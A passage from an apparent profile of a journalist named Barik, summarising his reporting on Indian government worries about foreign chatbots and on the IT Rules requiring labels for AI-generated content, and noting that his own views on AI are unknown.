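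The explainer also reported a worry inside the government about foreign AI services, some of which came free with Indian telecom subscriptions. If a civil servant uploaded an internal note to a chatbot for a summary, the company running the chatbot might be able to infer the person's role and, from many such requests, what the government was planning. Officials were also discussing whether anonymised data from millions of Indian users could help global firms. Unnamed sources said one question was whether to "protect" official systems from foreign AI services. Shankar IAS Parliament gives no example of a company drawing such conclusions from officials' requests.

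The explainer's use of unnamed sources is no reason to credit Barik with it. His 2021 exclusives on the data protection bill also relied on unnamed sources, but so does much other policy reporting.

### Labels on AI-made content

The other article dealt with draft amendments to the IT Rules that the government released in October 2025 to curb deepfakes and other "synthetically generated information", the Rules' term for AI-made or AI-altered content that looks or sounds real. Vision IAS's *As India looks to mandate AI content labelling* (2025) summarises it. The November explainer covered the draft too, and Shankar IAS Parliament sets out the steps it described:

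- A user who uploads something to a social media platform must declare whether it is synthetic.
- The platform must use "reasonable and appropriate technical measures", such as automated detection tools, to check the declaration.
- If the declaration or the check shows that the content is synthetic, the platform must label it clearly.

A platform that failed to do this could lose its safe harbour, whereas the guidelines had carried no penalty. The draft also made platforms responsible for checking users' declarations, such as a claim that a fake video of a minister was real. It required "reasonable and proportionate" measures but also referred to ensuring that no synthetic content appeared without a declaration or label, so it was unclear how a court would treat a platform that had made a sensible check and missed a fake.

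The government notified the final rules in February 2026. The draft had required a visual label to cover at least 10% of the display, but the final rules require a prominent label and set no minimum size. Platforms have more freedom over the design, but no measurement they can use to prove that a label is large enough.

In April 2026 the ministry proposed tightening the requirement, according to Vision IAS's *Constant AI Labelling, Lasting Pain* (2026). The label would have to stay clearly visible for the whole duration of the content, so a notice in the first few seconds of a video would not be enough.

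### His own views on AI

No good evidence shows whether Barik has publicly stated a view on AI risk or regulation. The worries about foreign chatbots described in the Express explainer came from inside the government, so they would not reveal his opinion even if he wrote the article.

He has given opinions on other subjects, including riders' pay and privacy under the drone rules. But his writing on drones and tipping doesn't show whether he would favour strict rules for AI companies or would distrust the government to write them.
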